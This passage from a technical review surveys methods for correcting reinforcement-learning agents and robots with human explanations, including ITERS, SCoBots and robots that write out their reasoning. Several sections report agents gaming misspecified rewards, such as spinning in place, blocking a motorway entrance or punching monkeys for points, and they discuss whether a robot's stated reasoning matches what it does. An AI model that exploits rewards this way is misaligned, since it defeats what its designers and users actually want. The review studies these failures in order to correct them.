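Guan and colleagues also tried using the boxes more directly, to make the agent attend to the same places as the trainer. They added a penalty whenever a map of the agent's attention differed from the boxes, but the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that deep reinforcement learning may be too unstable for such a penalty. They also trained a separate network to predict the boxes and hid everything outside them, but this helped only in Pong.

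Aligning attention can work when an agent copies an expert instead of learning from reward. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games or drove a simulated car. They trained a network to copy the people's actions while concentrating its activity on the same parts of the image. GABRIL's improvement over plain copying was 179% larger than the next best method's in the Atari games and 76% larger in the driving task. This fits Guan and colleagues' suspicion, because recorded actions give a network fixed targets, whereas a Q-network's targets shift as it learns. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams measured attention differently and GABRIL used gaze while Guan and colleagues used boxes. People can provide gaze data without extra effort, but even experts sometimes look at things that don't matter.

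Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND with real trainers only in Enduro. The trainers were three graduate students, and each method had three runs of up to 30 minutes. EXPAND's runs collected 2,026 explained verdicts on average, and the runs without boxes collected 2,405 plain ones. Adding explanations reduced the number of verdicts by only 16%, and the resulting agents did significantly better. These totals amount to 68 to 80 verdicts a minute, so a key press may have been counted once for every frame the program applied it to. The trial shows that people can explain verdicts quickly, but three runs per method give only a rough idea of how much the agent gains.

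### ITERS: a marked stretch and a reason

In the EXPAND experiments, the trainer wanted what the game rewarded. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a system that lets users correct a reward that leaves out something they want.

One of their tests uses an agent on a 5 × 5 grid that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step forward, and 0 for turning. If the goal is three cells ahead, walking there gives a total reward of 1 − 3 = −2, while turning on the spot gives 0, so the agent spins until time runs out.

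ITERS corrects such behaviour in repeated rounds:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the user reviews its ten best episodes according to the current reward.
2. The user marks a short stretch, of at most five or seven steps, in which the agent misbehaves.
3. The user explains the mark by naming a feature of the state, an action, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
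4. The program makes 10,000 copies of the stretch that keep the named part and randomise the rest. For a rule, it generates random stretches that all satisfy the rule.
5. A neural network learns from the copies to predict how often the user has marked a given kind of behaviour, and its output changes the reward in the next round.

To correct the spinning agent, the user marks a sequence of four turns and gives the turns as the reason. Copies of the marked sequence keep the turns but place the agent and the goal anywhere on the grid, so a single mark counts against spinning everywhere. In EXPAND, the person judges individual actions, but no single turn is wrong in this case. Gajcin and colleagues chose to work with sequences of actions because some faults, such as a car gradually speeding up too much, show only over several steps.

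The agent's new reward is

r = R_env + λR_s

where R_env is the original reward, R_s is the network's output for the last few steps, and λ sets the strength of the correction. More marks mean a larger penalty, so R_s has to count as a negative number. With λ at 0.1 and one mark, each turn that completes a run of four costs 0.1. An agent with 20 steps left can complete 17 such runs, which makes spinning worth −1.7, still better than the −2 for walking to the goal. A second mark doubles the cost to 3.4, and walking becomes the better choice. A user may therefore have to repeat a complaint that the network has already understood, simply to make it count for more.

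### How much effort ITERS takes

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a reward that left out one penalty. They report the number of marks for the best value of λ they tried.

| Task | Missing cost | What the user marked | Explanation | Best λ | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Turning | Four turns in a row | Action: the turns | 0.1 | 3 |
| Inventory | Deliveries | More than five orders in a week | Rule: more than five orders | 0.5 | 4.34 |
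| Highway | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Feature: the car's sideways position | 2 | 123.33 |

With these settings, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. In the highway task, the researchers compared the number of lane changes because the overall rewards hardly differed.

A program simulated the user in all three tasks. Counting only the marks underestimates the work a person would have to do. The grid world took 50 rounds with ten episodes to review in each, so a person might watch 500 episodes to place three marks.

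Gajcin and colleagues attribute the high number of marks on the highway to the complexity of the task. The simulated user also contributed by marking every bad stretch on the highway but at most one per round in the grid world. The type of explanation may also have mattered. The user named the car's sideways position, so each set of copies kept one particular sequence of positions, with only slight noise. If a car can move only one lane at a time, five consecutive positions on a four-lane road can include three or more lane changes in 90 different ways. Each mark directly covers one of these, and the network has to generalise to the others. A rule that counted lane changes would cover all 90. ITERS accepts such rules, but the researchers didn't use one on the highway.

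The results also depended heavily on λ. In the grid world, 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to correct the agent within 50 rounds, and 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because large penalties discouraged good actions too. The inventory agent succeeded with 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 but not with 0.01. On the highway, 2 was enough, but 0.5 and 1 were not. The best value varied by a factor of 20 between tasks. The researchers could compare each agent with one trained on the correct reward, but ITERS is meant for users who don't know the correct reward and so can't make that comparison.

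When the program keeps the turns and randomises the positions, the resulting copies show the agent jumping around the grid as it turns. The network could learn to recognise these impossible jumps instead of the turns. ITERS reduces this risk by also raising the count for stored stretches of real behaviour that match the explanation. Gajcin and colleagues hope to make the copies more realistic.

The ITERS experiments didn't include a version with marks but no explanations, so we can't tell from them how much the explanations contributed. An ITERS user says only what was wrong, so the agent has to find a replacement action itself, guided by the rest of its reward. In the Mario system, the player supplies that action.

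### Human explanations since 2025

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes methods that use explanations to help a person correct a policy from methods that correct it automatically. In one example of human correction, non-experts state what a failing agent should have done and what it should never do. Cheng and colleagues object that this requires people to find the decisive moments and write the rules. One automated method finds those moments, tries random actions there, and stores any that turn a loss into a win, so that the agent can use them when it reaches the same state again. This resembles a Mario patch, but it works only if winning is what the user wants, because an automated method that judges repairs by the existing reward can't detect that the reward is wrong.

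Nayak and colleagues have since tested a combination like the one in ITERS with feedback from real people. They added a learned human reward, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary reward of a simulated off-road robot. The human reward was learned from 350 comparisons between routes, each tagged with the reasons for the choice. They also tried a form of smoothing that discourages very large values or abrupt changes in the learned reward. Three annotators then compared routes without knowing which policy had produced them.

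| Human reward learned from | Successful runs, λ = 0.1 | Successful runs, λ = 0.2 | Annotators' preference, λ = 0.1 | Annotators' preference, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices with smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

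Adding reasons to choices alone helped considerably, but adding smoothing instead helped at least as much and required nothing more from the people giving feedback. With smoothing in place, adding reasons raised the success rate at one setting of λ and lowered it at the other. Reasons would have looked much more valuable without the smoothing comparison, and the ITERS experiments would have benefited from a similar control.

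Better-chosen comparisons can also reduce the need for explanations. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a faulty reward from preferences alone. Each comparison pairs a run by the current agent with a run by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the original reward already ranks the pair correctly, training favours leaving it unchanged. Otherwise, training favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one. This suits faults in which the reward is too high. In a traffic simulation, for example, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles couldn't join.

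The method matched or beat all the baselines in four environments, including traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns. It sets the size of the correction from the preferences themselves, so nobody has to choose a λ as in ITERS. Programs supplied the preferences, and none of the baselines used explanations, so the experiments don't show which approach would take people less effort.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) replaces the boxes with language. It uses demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" to teach a robot arm to carry a coffee mug. A language model selects which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter to the instruction. The robot then learns a reward function, with a penalty if adding noise to the other numbers changes the reward. This penalty closely resembles EXPAND's invariance loss, but it applies to the reward for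 a single state instead of the value. That reward excludes later rewards, so a trainer does less harm by leaving out something that matters only later, like the taxi's destination.

In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction without the penalty. The penalty also handled the language model's mistakes better than deleting the numbers the model marked as irrelevant, because the robot could still learn from a number that was wrongly marked. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest route to infer what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. The team also used 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot. The trajectories chosen using the learned reward fell short of the best ones by 45% less than the rival method's. Two experts gave those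 demonstrations based on assigned preferences, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users' own explanations would work.

Explanations can also be used to train language models that judge other models' answers. Such a judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges that write a critique with each verdict. During training, a judge earns reward for a correct verdict and for making the same main arguments as a human critic. For both models tested, this worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques are expensive to collect, so the paper proposes an additional model to reduce the number needed.

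People may not have to explain every correction. Hwang and colleagues, the team behind the toy-box example, trained reward functions to prefer a robot that picked up the larger of two cubes, then swapped the cubes' colours. When every comparison came with a reason, the learned reward ranked 82% of the new pairs correctly. When only a quarter did, it ranked 78% correctly, compared with 54% to 60% when none did. Varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy slightly, to 87%. A program wrote these reasons and they always named the true cause, but people may give vague or mistaken ones. People also have to decide which corrections to explain, unless the agent can name what it is uncertain about, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

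## A robot that says what it is unsure about

Players of the Mario game can ask about a fault, and users of EXPAND and ITERS can explain one, but only after they notice it themselves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the robot starts the exchange. It works out which part of a person's teaching was unclear, names that part in a fixed sentence and asks for another demonstration.

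Earlier robots used explanations to ask for help only after something had gone wrong. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had a person and a robot fill a shelf together. When the robot failed, it explained the failure and how the person could help. Whether the pair resolved it depended on both the type of failure and how much the robot explained. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), people watched simulated failures, some with hand-written explanations, and had to name the cause and suggest a solution. With Merker et al.'s method, the robot can ask for help before it fails, because the method looks for gaps in the demonstrations.

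### Unimportant or neglected

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table by guiding it by hand. The mug stays upright every time, but it passes 10 cm from a laptop in one demonstration and 40 cm from it in another. The person may not mind how close the mug gets, or may have been too focused on the mug to keep it away from the laptop. With standard methods, the variation is treated as a sign that the person doesn't mind, so the robot learns that the laptop is unimportant.

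The robot's reward for a path τ is a weighted sum of features, θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …, where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i along the path and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. Usual models of demonstrators assume that people are more likely to show paths with higher rewards, and use a single number for how reliably they do so. Merker, Walker and Bobu use a separate number, βᵢ, for each feature:

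P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

A high βᵢ means the person attended closely to feature i, and a βᵢ of 0 means they ignored it. Suppose two paths are identical except that one stays 20 cm further from the laptop, and θ for that distance is 0.1 per centimetre. If β is 1, the person is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to demonstrate the more distant path. If β is 0, both paths are equally likely, but the same is true if β is 1 and θ is 0. The formula contains only the product of β and θ, so the robot can't tell from more demonstrations of the same kind whether the person overlooked the distance or didn't care about it.

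### Finding the gap

The robot can still detect that one of the two has occurred, because a feature that someone controls carefully varies little from one demonstration to the next. How little depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators for each possible combination of features they might attend to, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when they didn't. They fitted each set of results with a chi-squared curve, a standard description of how sample variances are distributed.

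The table gives an invented example with ten demonstrations. The odds assume chi-squared curves with nine degrees of freedom and no prior reason to suspect any feature.

| Feature | Variance in the demonstrations | Typical if attended to | Typical if neglected | Odds that it was neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the mug (degrees²) | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 to 34 |
| Height above the table (cm²) | 12 | 10 | 50 | 1 to 19 |
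| Distance to the person (cm²) | 95 | 100 | 250 | 1 to 5 |
| Distance to the laptop (cm²) | 90 | 40 | 100 | 7 to 1 |

The distances to the person and the laptop vary by about the same amount, but only the distance to the laptop varies more than it should. The robot compares all 16 combinations of neglected features and picks the most probable one, which here is "only the laptop" at about 67%.

Features that nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple, also vary a lot. A language model removes these first so the robot doesn't waste the person's time on them. Removing them also keeps the calculation manageable, since each additional feature doubles the number of combinations.

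The robot then fills in its template, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. Unlike the Mario bot's template, this one isn't editable and doesn't give a reason for an action. The statement reports the result of a calculation that the robot then uses, so it faithfully describes the robot's uncertainty even if the calculation has picked the wrong feature.

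### Two sets of demonstrations

A person who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt. If the robot treated the new demonstrations like the old ones, it could learn to keep away from laptops but stop avoiding coffee spills. Merker et al.'s method therefore uses different values of β for the two sets. In the first set, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the others. In the targeted set, it is the other way round.

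Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the high value is 1 and the low value 0.1, and that the robot has ten first demonstrations and three targeted ones. Each demonstration's evidence about a feature is weighted in proportion to β. For the laptop, the first set has a total weight of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the targeted set 3 × 1 = 3, so the targeted demonstrations supply 75% of the evidence, compared with 23% if all demonstrations had equal weight. For the mug's tilt, they supply only 3%, so slight carelessness about tilt in those demonstrations does little harm.

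If the arm now stays well clear of the laptop, the robot learns that the distance matters. If the distance still varies, the robot can no longer attribute this to inattention, because it has assumed a high β. The best fit is then a weight near zero on the distance, which means the person is indifferent to it.

In simulation, programs gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, followed by up to five targeted ones. When the first ten ignored one feature, asking about the feature the method had identified led to a better reward than asking about random features, and this held for each of the four. When they ignored two, the size of the advantage depended on the pair. But when they ignored height above the table, the robot scored well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be low as well.

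### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker, Walker and Bobu then tested the explanations on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Everyone tried three conditions: the robot gave no guidance before a demonstration, first carried out the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each person did two tasks under each condition and gave three demonstrations per task. The robot's starting demonstrations had neglected the distance to the person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other.

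The researchers added these to the starting demonstrations, learned a reward from the combined set, and calculated the true quality of the paths with the highest learned reward. They scaled quality so that the best and worst available paths differ by 1.

| | No guidance | Watched the robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
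| Average length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| Tasks in which people reported emphasising the neglected feature, out of 24 | 20 | 15 | 23 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation condition improved the reward, and its advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The improvement was small, about 2% of the scale. Differences in workload and preference were not significant.

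Watching the robot seems to have misled some people. Without guidance, participants mostly tried to cover everything, so they gave the neglected feature some attention. After watching the robot, they looked for a particular fault, and in nine of the 24 tasks they emphasised only features the robot had already learned. Even so, five people liked watching the robot best. One found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to respond to a description. Others preferred the explanation because it let them concentrate on one thing.

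### How much the explanation contributed

The reward comparison depends on how the demonstrations were weighted. The researchers used the two sets of weights only in the explanation condition, because the robot had told people what to attend to only in that condition. When they weighted all the demonstrations in that condition equally, the result fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

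So most of the measured benefit came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The explanation justified that interpretation by giving the robot reason to assume that people were attending to the named feature. But the robot identifies the feature before it asks, so it could apply the same weights without telling anyone. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a further benefit from the explanation, and the weighted results slightly favoured it.

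The demonstrations changed, though not quite as the researchers had intended. People took less care with features the robot hadn't mentioned. When it asked about the distance to the person, the standard deviation of the distance to the laptop across participants was 3.4 times as large as without guidance. The weights are meant to compensate for this lack of care. But the average distance to the person barely changed, with a score of 0.418 after an explanation and 0.412 without guidance.

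One reason is that people understood the robot's request in two ways. Some kept the arm as far as possible from the object the robot had named. Others thought the robot was asking for a safe working distance and kept the arm closer than they had without an explanation. The template names a feature but leaves out the robot's current belief about it, such as "I think I may pass within 10 cm of the laptop". Merker, Walker and Bobu suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

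The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers supplied the name of the neglected feature instead of letting the robot detect it. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the robot is wrong, but the weights suggest that an error could harm what the robot learns. If the robot named the mug's tilt when the person had neglected the laptop, it would discount ten good demonstrations of how to hold the mug. It would also keep treating the careless distances to the laptop as deliberate, and the person would have no reason to correct them.

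### Answering with a choice

Guiding an arm by hand is tiring, and people have to demonstrate again what they failed to demonstrate the first time. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), lets people choose between two paths instead. The robot uses the same diagnosis to decide what to ask. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its estimate for the neglected one, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then shows the two paths it should learn the most from having people compare, which will usually differ in the neglected feature. In simulation, starting from these corrected estimates improved the learned reward by an average of 13% after five choices, compared with starting from the uncorrected ones.

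Another 12 people tried the system with and without the corrected starting point, and with and without a sentence naming the uncertain feature, making ten choices per task. Each addition alone improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and the two together improved it most. This is stronger evidence for explanations than the demonstration study gives. But when the robot gives an explanation, the method also assumes that the person's choice depends only on the named feature, so, as in that study, part of the gain may come from how the robot interprets the choice. The explanations were also always correct in both studies.

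This time the explanations did reduce workload, from about 25 to 17 on the 100-point scale. People also found the choices easier and better understood what the robot was trying to learn. An explanation can remove the effort of deciding what to look at, but not the physical effort of demonstrating. When Merker and colleagues compared the two studies, people rated the physical demand of choosing at 3.8 and of demonstrating at 31.7, though overall workload did not differ significantly.

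The participants still had no significant preference for explanations. One "liked balancing" the features without help, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest. The simulations suggest that choosing this priority is a real difficulty. When the first demonstrations had neglected one feature and the simulated user judged only by that feature, the learned reward improved for a few questions and then declined.

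This happens because the answers show that distance to the laptop matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the mug upright. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If repeated answers push the laptop's weight to 0.8, the squares of all the others can add up to no more than 0.36. The robot then gives too much weight to avoiding the laptop and too little to keeping the coffee from spilling. Merker and colleagues propose widening the request as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

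### Asking whether a difference matters

Neither study included people who were indifferent to a neglected feature. The researchers told all participants which features mattered. In the simulations, the irrelevant features were objects such as apples and forks, which a language model could filter out by common sense. It is harder to recognise that a person doesn't care about their old laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

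A forerunner of this work already asked that question. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a home robot that trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when someone asks it to fetch a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused it. Their framework has four steps:

1. The user demonstrates once what the robot should have done.
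2. The program edits the scene, for example by changing the mug's material or removing an object, and runs the robot's policy in each version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
3. It shows the user this successful run and asks whether the edited property should matter to the task.
4. If the user says no, the program copies the demonstration with every available value of that property, keeps the actions the same and retrains the policy on the copies.

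The successful run is a counterfactual explanation, and a faithful one, because the program obtains it by running the policy. But it can't show what the owner wants. One owner may want the robot to handle all mugs alike, while another may consider the glass object a cup and want the robot to leave it alone. The answer to the question in the third step settles which of these the owner wants.

As in CAIPI, the user identifies what should not count. The user has to check only the property that the program has found, which helped a great deal. In a pilot study, five people tried to list the relevant properties without seeing a counterfactual, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what affected the robot. The other three listed too few because they thought only of the scene in front of them. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for example,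 they listed the target's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would always be a pan.

In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses about failures in three simulated tasks: moving to a coloured goal, using a key to reach a goal behind a door, and placing objects on a table with a robot arm. Counterfactuals made them significantly better at identifying the cause of the failure in all three tasks (p < 0.001). The benefit was largest in the table task, which had 29 possible shapes and 81 colours. The paper calls this a comparison between separate groups, but it also describes participants answering first without the counterfactual and then with it. If the same people did both, some of the improvement could come from answering a second time.

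Peng and colleagues also varied what the user was supposed to want. When the instruction made a property matter, as colour does in "go to the yellow goal", participants recognised that it mattered 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, the program would have trained the agent to ignore something the user cared about.

The researchers then retrained agents, using the correct property as often as the participants had identified it and a random one the rest of the time. More accurate answers led to faster adaptation. But no participant repaired an agent from start to finish, because an ideal demonstrator supplied the demonstrations. The program also needs a list of the properties that might matter and a way to edit them in an image, and it finds the right edit by trying them all. The user can say only that a property matters or that it doesn't, so someone who would accept a blue or green mug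 but not a red one can't tell the robot that.

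## Agents that act through concepts or reasoning people can edit

Peng and colleagues' program had to search for the property that a robot's policy depended on, because the policy could have used anything in the camera image. Other researchers build agents that base their decisions on something people can read, either a list of named quantities or reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. A person can then change the action by editing the quantities or the reasoning. The Mario program, by contrast, writes its explanation after the bot has chosen an action, and editing that explanation doesn't change the bot's behavior until the program has trained a patch.

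### From objects to relations to actions

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. One function, g, turns an input image x into a list of concepts c that people have names for, such as an object's colour or position. Another function, f, predicts the answer y from c alone, so deleting a concept from the list removes it from the decision.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted this design to game-playing agents, which they call SCoBots. They added a layer for the relations between objects, because these are often what matters in a game. The table uses invented numbers to show the layers for Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

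| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Each object's type, position, previous position, size and colour | The ball is at height 90, the agent's paddle at 70 and the opponent's at 88 |
| Relations | The results of fixed functions such as distance and speed | The ball is 20 above the agent's paddle, and the opponent's paddle is 18 above it |
| Action | A choice made by a decision tree | If the ball is more than 5 above the agent's paddle, move up |

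The part that picks the action starts as a small neural network, which learns by trial and error. The researchers then fit a decision tree to the network and replace the network with the tree, so the path through the tree shows exactly how the agent chose its action. In a skiing game, for example, one agent steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

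### The agent that watched its opponent

The tree for Pong showed that, in the state Delfosse and colleagues inspected, the agent chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which probably made the paddle the more reliable guide.

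To confirm the dependence, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the score of an ordinary deep network trained on the same game. Saliency maps had not revealed the deep network's problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for an agent that plays Pong properly.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

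| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About random |
| SCoBot with every concept | 17.2 | About random |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still plays well |
| Person | 14.6 | Not tested |
| Random play | −20.7 | Not tested |

Nobody could have found the fault or recognised the repair from the ordinary scores, because the difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is much smaller than the variation between runs.

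The hidden-opponent test is good evidence of the fault but adds little evidence about the repair. An agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input whether the opponent is visible or not, so it should play both versions equally well. The researchers couldn't know in advance whether an agent could win without that information, but it could, by returning near-vertical shots that are hard for the opponent to reach.

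The removal also has to be complete. If a user deleted only the distance between the two paddles and left both positions in the list, a neural network could recover the distance by subtracting one position from the other, and a decision tree could approximate it with several comparisons. Deleting the opponent itself prevents this because it removes one of the two positions. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all the relations, the networks did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, whereas the trees did worse in six.

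The researchers also fixed the fault by adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. The agent still received the opponent's position but learned not to rely on it. It learned faster as well, because a beginner now hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200.

### Edits that remove too much

Deleting a concept affects every state in the game, so it has a much broader effect than a Mario patch. For example, a Pong agent without the concept of the opponent's position can't aim at the part of the court the opponent has left open.

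Such edits can make an agent perform worse. In Boxing, the SCoBot with every concept scored 97.1, while the one whose concepts the researchers had pruned scored 69.0. The pruned concepts included the objects' previous positions and speeds, so the agent may no longer have been able to tell how the other boxer was moving, though the researchers didn't test whether this caused the drop.

Pruning doesn't help if the reward is wrong, but named concepts make it easy to write a new one. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and their agents then completed the level. The new reward can also be wrong. In the skiing game, they rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop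 between them. It skied on only after they added a reward for speed. With both rewards, it scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without them and −4,336 for a person.

Training took 7.5 hours on average, compared with seconds for a Mario patch. The researchers made all these corrections themselves and didn't test whether other people could read the trees or choose the right concept to delete. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the same criticism of work on concept bottlenecks in general, saying that researchers promise interpretability but "rarely test this in human studies".

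SCoBots also depend on an accurate list of objects, which a program read from the game's memory in these experiments. When the researchers simulated a worse detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, network versions of the agents learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. A harder problem is representing things that aren't objects, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The current concepts can't describe the maze, so neither the agent nor the user could refer to it.

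### Robots that write before they move

A robot in a kitchen may meet objects that no designer put on a list. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore use ordinary language as the readable layer. They started with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that receives a camera image and an instruction and produces a movement. They trained it to write six things before each movement:

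1. the task, in its own words
2. a plan, such as "move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it"
3. the current step of the plan, and why it comes next
4. a direction, such as "move left"
5. the position of the robot's gripper in the image
6. the name and position of each object

The model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. Changing the text can therefore change the movement that follows.

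Programs, rather than people, wrote the training examples. Over seven days, they labelled more than 2.5 million steps from recordings of a robot that people had operated by remote control. An object detector located the objects, the recorded motion supplied the directions of movement, and Google's Gemini 1.0 wrote plans and short reasons that fitted the movements. Gemini had no part in choosing those movements and explained them only afterwards. The trained robot learned from these explanations to write its reasons before it moves.

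Writing out the reasoning still improved performance. In 314 trials per method on a real robot arm, the reasoning model succeeded 66% of the time from a familiar camera angle and 64% from an unfamiliar one, compared with 44% and 30% for OpenVLA, which was trained on the same recordings without the reasoning. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task succeeded 48% of the time from both angles. Much of the benefit therefore came from also writing about positions and directions.

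### One correction per attempt

A robot's written reasoning can show where an attempt went wrong. In one trial, Zawalski and colleagues asked the robot to pick up a screwdriver, and it reached for a hammer. In the list of objects in its reasoning, the robot had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, so the mistake was in recognition rather than planning or movement.

To test whether people could correct such mistakes, the researchers used three of their hardest kinds of task: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that isn't yellow. The robot succeeded in 32% of attempts on its own. The researchers then let an operator interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot acted on the new text for five steps before writing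 its own again.

The researchers report that this raised the success rate "by 48%". The corrected rate would be 80% if they mean percentage points, as they do elsewhere, or 47% if they mean a relative increase.

OpenVLA and RT-2-X, a larger robot model, received the same kind of help. These models don't write out their reasoning, so ChatGPT rewrote the instruction to include the operator's remark. Neither model benefited as much. This is better evidence than the Mario study has, because it includes a comparison with agents that were corrected in another way. But it doesn't show how much people learned from reading the reasoning, because an operator, like a Mario player, can spot a mistake just by watching. The remark about the back right corner also gives the robot part of the answer.

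The correction is also temporary, because it replaces text for five steps and leaves the network unchanged. The robot may reach for the hammer again on the next attempt. A Mario patch, by contrast, stays in the policy. Spoken corrections have to be stored in some form of memory to be reused later.

### Less writing and more drawing

Writing out its reasoning slowed Zawalski and colleagues' robot, which produced about 350 pieces of text and action code for each movement, compared with seven for OpenVLA. Reusing the plan and other high-level text for five steps made the robot 24% faster without reducing its success rate.

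*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) goes further and removes the written reasoning when the robot acts. One method trains the model on written reasoning but omits it from some examples, so the model can also act without it. On a standard set of 90 simulated tasks, this method succeeded about 90% of the time, matching full written reasoning. On a real robot, methods of this kind ran about three times as fast as full written reasoning and clearly outperformed a model never trained on reasoning, but full written reasoning still performed best.

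So part of the benefit comes from training on the reasoning, and the robot keeps that part even if it doesn't write any reasoning when it acts. Skipping the written reasoning makes the robot faster but leaves nothing for a person to edit. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several recent robot models that reason in latent form (internal numbers instead of words), which would pose the same problem.

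Other successors keep an editable layer but replace the words with drawings. With *MolmoAct* (2025), the user draws the gripper's intended path on the camera image as a line with up to four straight segments. The paper argues that language is too ambiguous for precise control. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives examples of the problem. A robot holding an object and told to move left headed for a towel on its left, as if told to put the object there. "Move right" could send a robot to either a carrot or a cube. That paper tries to make robots follow such commands better by changing their training.

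In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), the robot sketches its plan, and the user can inspect and redraw the sketch after each reasoning step, before the robot moves. The user might correct a misplaced mark, or redraw a workable plan to send the arm along another route. This comes close to a two-way explanation, since both sides use the same kind of sketch. But a drawn line, like a demonstration, doesn't show the reason for the route.

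### Whether the text drives the action

The network produces the robot's movement from the reasoning text, the camera image and the instruction, so it could act without using the text, whereas a SCoBot has to act through its concepts. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that the reasoning often correlated strongly with the actions. The network might produce that correlation by deriving both the text and the movement from the image, so a better test is to change the text and leave the image alone.

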